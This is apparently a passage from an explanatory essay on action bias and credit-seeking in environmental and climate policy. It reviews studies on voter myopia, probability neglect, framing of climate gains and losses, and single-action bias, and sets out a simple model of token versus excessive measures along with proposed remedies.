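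Both examples show that public concern affects how governments spend money. They don't show that people prefer cleaning up pollution to preventing it, since indoor air pollution is also an existing problem that could be cleaned up.

### Do voters and officials behave this way?

The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra provide better evidence about voters in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. The voting result supports the claim that prevention wins few votes, although disaster relief repairs a loss, which is different from improving a stable site.

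Voters don't always neglect prevention, however. In the experiment reported in *Preferences for Prevention* (2023), participants assumed that a costly disaster is costly to prevent, even when the researchers told them otherwise. They failed to prevent smaller disasters and overpaid to prevent large ones that had cheap solutions. If voters think like this, an official could win support for an expensive sea wall simply because the flood it would prevent sounds enormous.

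The evidence about officials is thinner. In *"Biases" in Adaptive Natural Resource Management*, Iftekhar and Pannell (2015) suggest that land and water managers "may feel that they will earn credit from their superiors", the public and the media for unjustified action (quoted in *Trump trap*, a blog post about action bias). This is a plausible guess, but they were interpreting earlier research in economics and psychology and did not measure how often managers act for credit.

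It is easier to get credit for effort when nobody knows what works. Ferraro and Pattanayak (2006), in *Money for Nothing?*, complained that conservation policy relied mostly on case studies that were not designed to show whether a project did better than no project. Without that evidence, a manager who fences a forest can report the miles of fence, but nobody can say how many animals would have survived if it had not been built.

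Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, also argues that elected leaders sometimes overreact on purpose to pander to voters and claim credit, or underreact on purpose to avoid blame. A deliberate underreaction may later lead to a deliberate overreaction. For example, a minister might ignore a polluted river for years because admitting the problem would invite blame, then announce a huge cleanup once the fish start dying. Maor adds that disproportionate policies can sometimes be effective, so a policy that looks excessive isn't necessarily a mistake.

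This is an argument about motives, and motives are hard to observe. The minister might have acted late because the evidence came late.

### Fear can look like a wish to act

In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, a 2008 working paper published in 2011, Zeckhauser and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein connect action bias with the credit people get for acting, "from themselves or from the public", though only credit from the public requires an audience.

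One of their examples is the anthrax scare of October 2001. Very few people died, but the government spent heavily on precautions and private institutions told people to take extraordinary care when opening their mail. That looks excessive now, but it was harder to judge at the time because nobody knew how many more letters were coming.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser also report an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description of the risk and others a vivid one. Their average offers were:

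| Description | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $241 | $59 |
| Vivid | $250 | $212 |

The second risk is a tenth of the first. With the plain description, people offered about 76% less to remove it than to remove the first, but with the vivid description they offered only 15% less. Each average comes from 13 to 20 people, so one person offering an extra $1,000 would have raised it by $50 to $77, which makes the exact figures less believable than the general pattern.

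This is evidence of probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is. It does not show a preference for acting, because participants were paying for a real reduction in risk and could not get the same reduction in the experiment by doing nothing.

Probability neglect could still make credit-seeking worse. Voters who have just seen a frightening report about arsenic may demand action whether the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, so an official can earn almost as much credit for removing the smaller risk as for removing the larger.

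### What counts as an improvement in the climate?

Whether a climate policy counts as an improvement depends on the reference point. In the 2002 chapter, Patt and Zeckhauser point out that economists usually start from a future without new limits on emissions, in which the economy grows and the climate gets worse. Compared with that future, a policy brings an environmental gain and an economic loss. One could just as easily start from today's economy and climate, and then unchecked warming is a loss and further growth is a gain.

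Suppose a policy would prevent 15 points of climate damage but give up 10 points of economic growth, and people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. If they start from the economists' baseline, a future without the policy, the policy scores 15 − 20 = −5 and they reject it. If they start from today, having no policy scores 10 − 30 = −20, while the policy scores 0 because it keeps the economy and the climate as they are. They then support the policy, although its effects are the same.

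Patt and Zeckhauser expect the economists' framing to weaken support for cutting emissions. Their 2000 surveys suggest the opposite, because it is this framing that presents climate policy as an improvement. An advocate who read both works would not know which framing to use.

People may need to see the improvement. A climate that warms by 2 degrees instead of 3 is better than it would have been, but it is still worse than today's, and officials cannot show people the difference. If visibility is what matters, action bias does little to encourage emissions cuts under either framing.

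The chapter's table of excessive and insensitive reactions also suggests that climate policy will struggle. Patt and Zeckhauser say people overreact to changes in money, near-term problems, and changes in probability near 0 or 1. They say people underreact to nonmonetary changes, later problems, and changes in mid-range probabilities. A carbon tax takes money from people immediately, whereas much of its benefit is a cooler climate decades from now.

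A clear pollution limit gives officials an achievement to announce. American air quality rules classify places by whether they have attained the standard, not by how much risk remains. An official who gets a city just under the limit can therefore declare success, while one who achieves the same reduction in a much dirtier city cannot.

European negotiators on acid rain chose a different limit, the most acid each ecosystem could take without observable harm. This led them to plan cuts of up to 90% in some places. Patt and Zeckhauser call the models behind the limit highly arbitrary, but say it helped countries agree. A somewhat arbitrary target may be worth having if the alternative is another ten years of negotiation.

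### If officials like to act, why do they do so little about climate change?

Critics of climate policy mostly complain that governments do too little. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2011) wrote in *Climate policy* that almost nothing had happened in Washington since the United States signed the 1992 climate treaty in Rio. Such inaction is hard to reconcile with the view that a love of action drives environmental policy.

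Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) suggest that people like to take one action, assume they have solved the problem, and move on. They call this single-action bias. For example, a homeowner might change the light bulbs and feel they have done enough about climate change. Likewise, a legislature that needs both a carbon price and subsidies for new technology may pass only the subsidies.

But legislators have other reasons to prefer subsidies. Big energy users oppose a carbon price, and Wagner and Zeckhauser estimate that the fossil fuel lobby spent $500 million fighting climate legislation in 2009 and 2010. Each country would also like the others to pay for the cuts. These reasons could explain most of the inaction even if single-action bias did not exist.

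Some experimental evidence suggests that offering one environmental measure can reduce support for another. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose to enrol households in green energy by default. Ho told WSKG (2019), a public broadcaster, that the result held among experienced policymakers with graduate degrees. She suggested single-action bias, the feeling of having done enough after one step, as a possible mechanism. Another possibility is that people overestimated how well the default would work and hoped it would solve the problem cheaply.

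### Token measures and excessive ones

An explanation that predicts both too little action and too much is not worth much unless it also predicts when each will happen. Suppose an official gets a fixed amount of credit *F* for doing anything at all, extra credit *s* for each unit of action, and opposition *c* for each unit. Her payoff from taking *a* units of action is

$$F + (s-c)a \qquad \text{for } a>0$$

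and zero if she does nothing. If *c* is greater than *s*, she should do the smallest thing that still earns *F*. If *s* is greater than *c*, she should keep going until the money or the problem runs out. The real benefit of the action appears nowhere in the formula, so she will do the right amount only by luck.

Drivers notice a carbon price whenever they buy petrol, but nobody can see the warming it prevents, so we should expect token measures. Cleaning up a notorious dump has a highly visible benefit, and federal funding keeps the cost to the local politician low. We should expect excessive cleanup in that case, especially if the public will accept nothing short of zero contamination.

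*Trump trap* offers Germany's nuclear policy as an example of action bias. Three days after the first explosion at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced plans to close Germany's oldest reactors. She had called nuclear power critical six months earlier. The utilities later claimed about €19 billion in damages, and the constitutional court ruled that they deserved appropriate compensation. The decision was fast and visible, but many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, so Merkel may have been giving voters a policy they wanted, not just showing them that the government was acting.

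### What might help?

Iftekhar and Pannell recommend comparing the costs and benefits of projects while managers are still designing them, and bringing in outside reviewers. In the county example, a cost-benefit test would favour the tanks, at $18 million against $12 million. The commissioner could ignore the result, but publishing the figures before she decides would at least let voters give her credit for choosing the tanks.

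A test of whether a cleanup is worthwhile has to use unbiased risk estimates. In their 2002 chapter, Patt and Zeckhauser warn that agencies often add a safety margin at each step of a risk calculation. If an analyst doubles the estimate at each of five steps, the final risk is 32 times too high, and a cleanup can look worthwhile when it isn't.

Iftekhar and Pannell also suggest asking managers to justify their decisions to outsiders. This could backfire if the outsiders are impressed by activity. It should work better if the outsiders ask what would have happened without the project, a comparison Ferraro and Pattanayak want conservationists to make.

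Patt and Zeckhauser propose a futures market in which people bet on environmental outcomes. If an energy company predicted no more than 1°C of warming over two decades while market prices implied 3°C, the company would have to explain why it wasn't betting on its own forecast. They also hope prices would respond to new policies and show which were "mere bandages".

Patt and Zeckhauser admit that investors may not want to tie up money for 50 years, and suggest betting on something measurable sooner, such as the concentration of greenhouse gases. But even a good law in one country might barely change the global concentration. The market would be better at exposing bad forecasts than token policies, and it would not help with the commissioner's tanks.

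Wagner and Zeckhauser would rather make use of people's liking for visible results. They want politicians to create "pockets of certainty", meaning climate measures with clear local and immediate benefits such as jobs. White roofs, which they also discuss, might qualify because they keep buildings cooler in summer and reduce the need for air conditioning. The danger is that a town might paint its roofs and do nothing more. Hagmann and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they told people how little the green energy default would achieve and played down the economic cost of the carbon tax, the default no longer reduced support for the tax.
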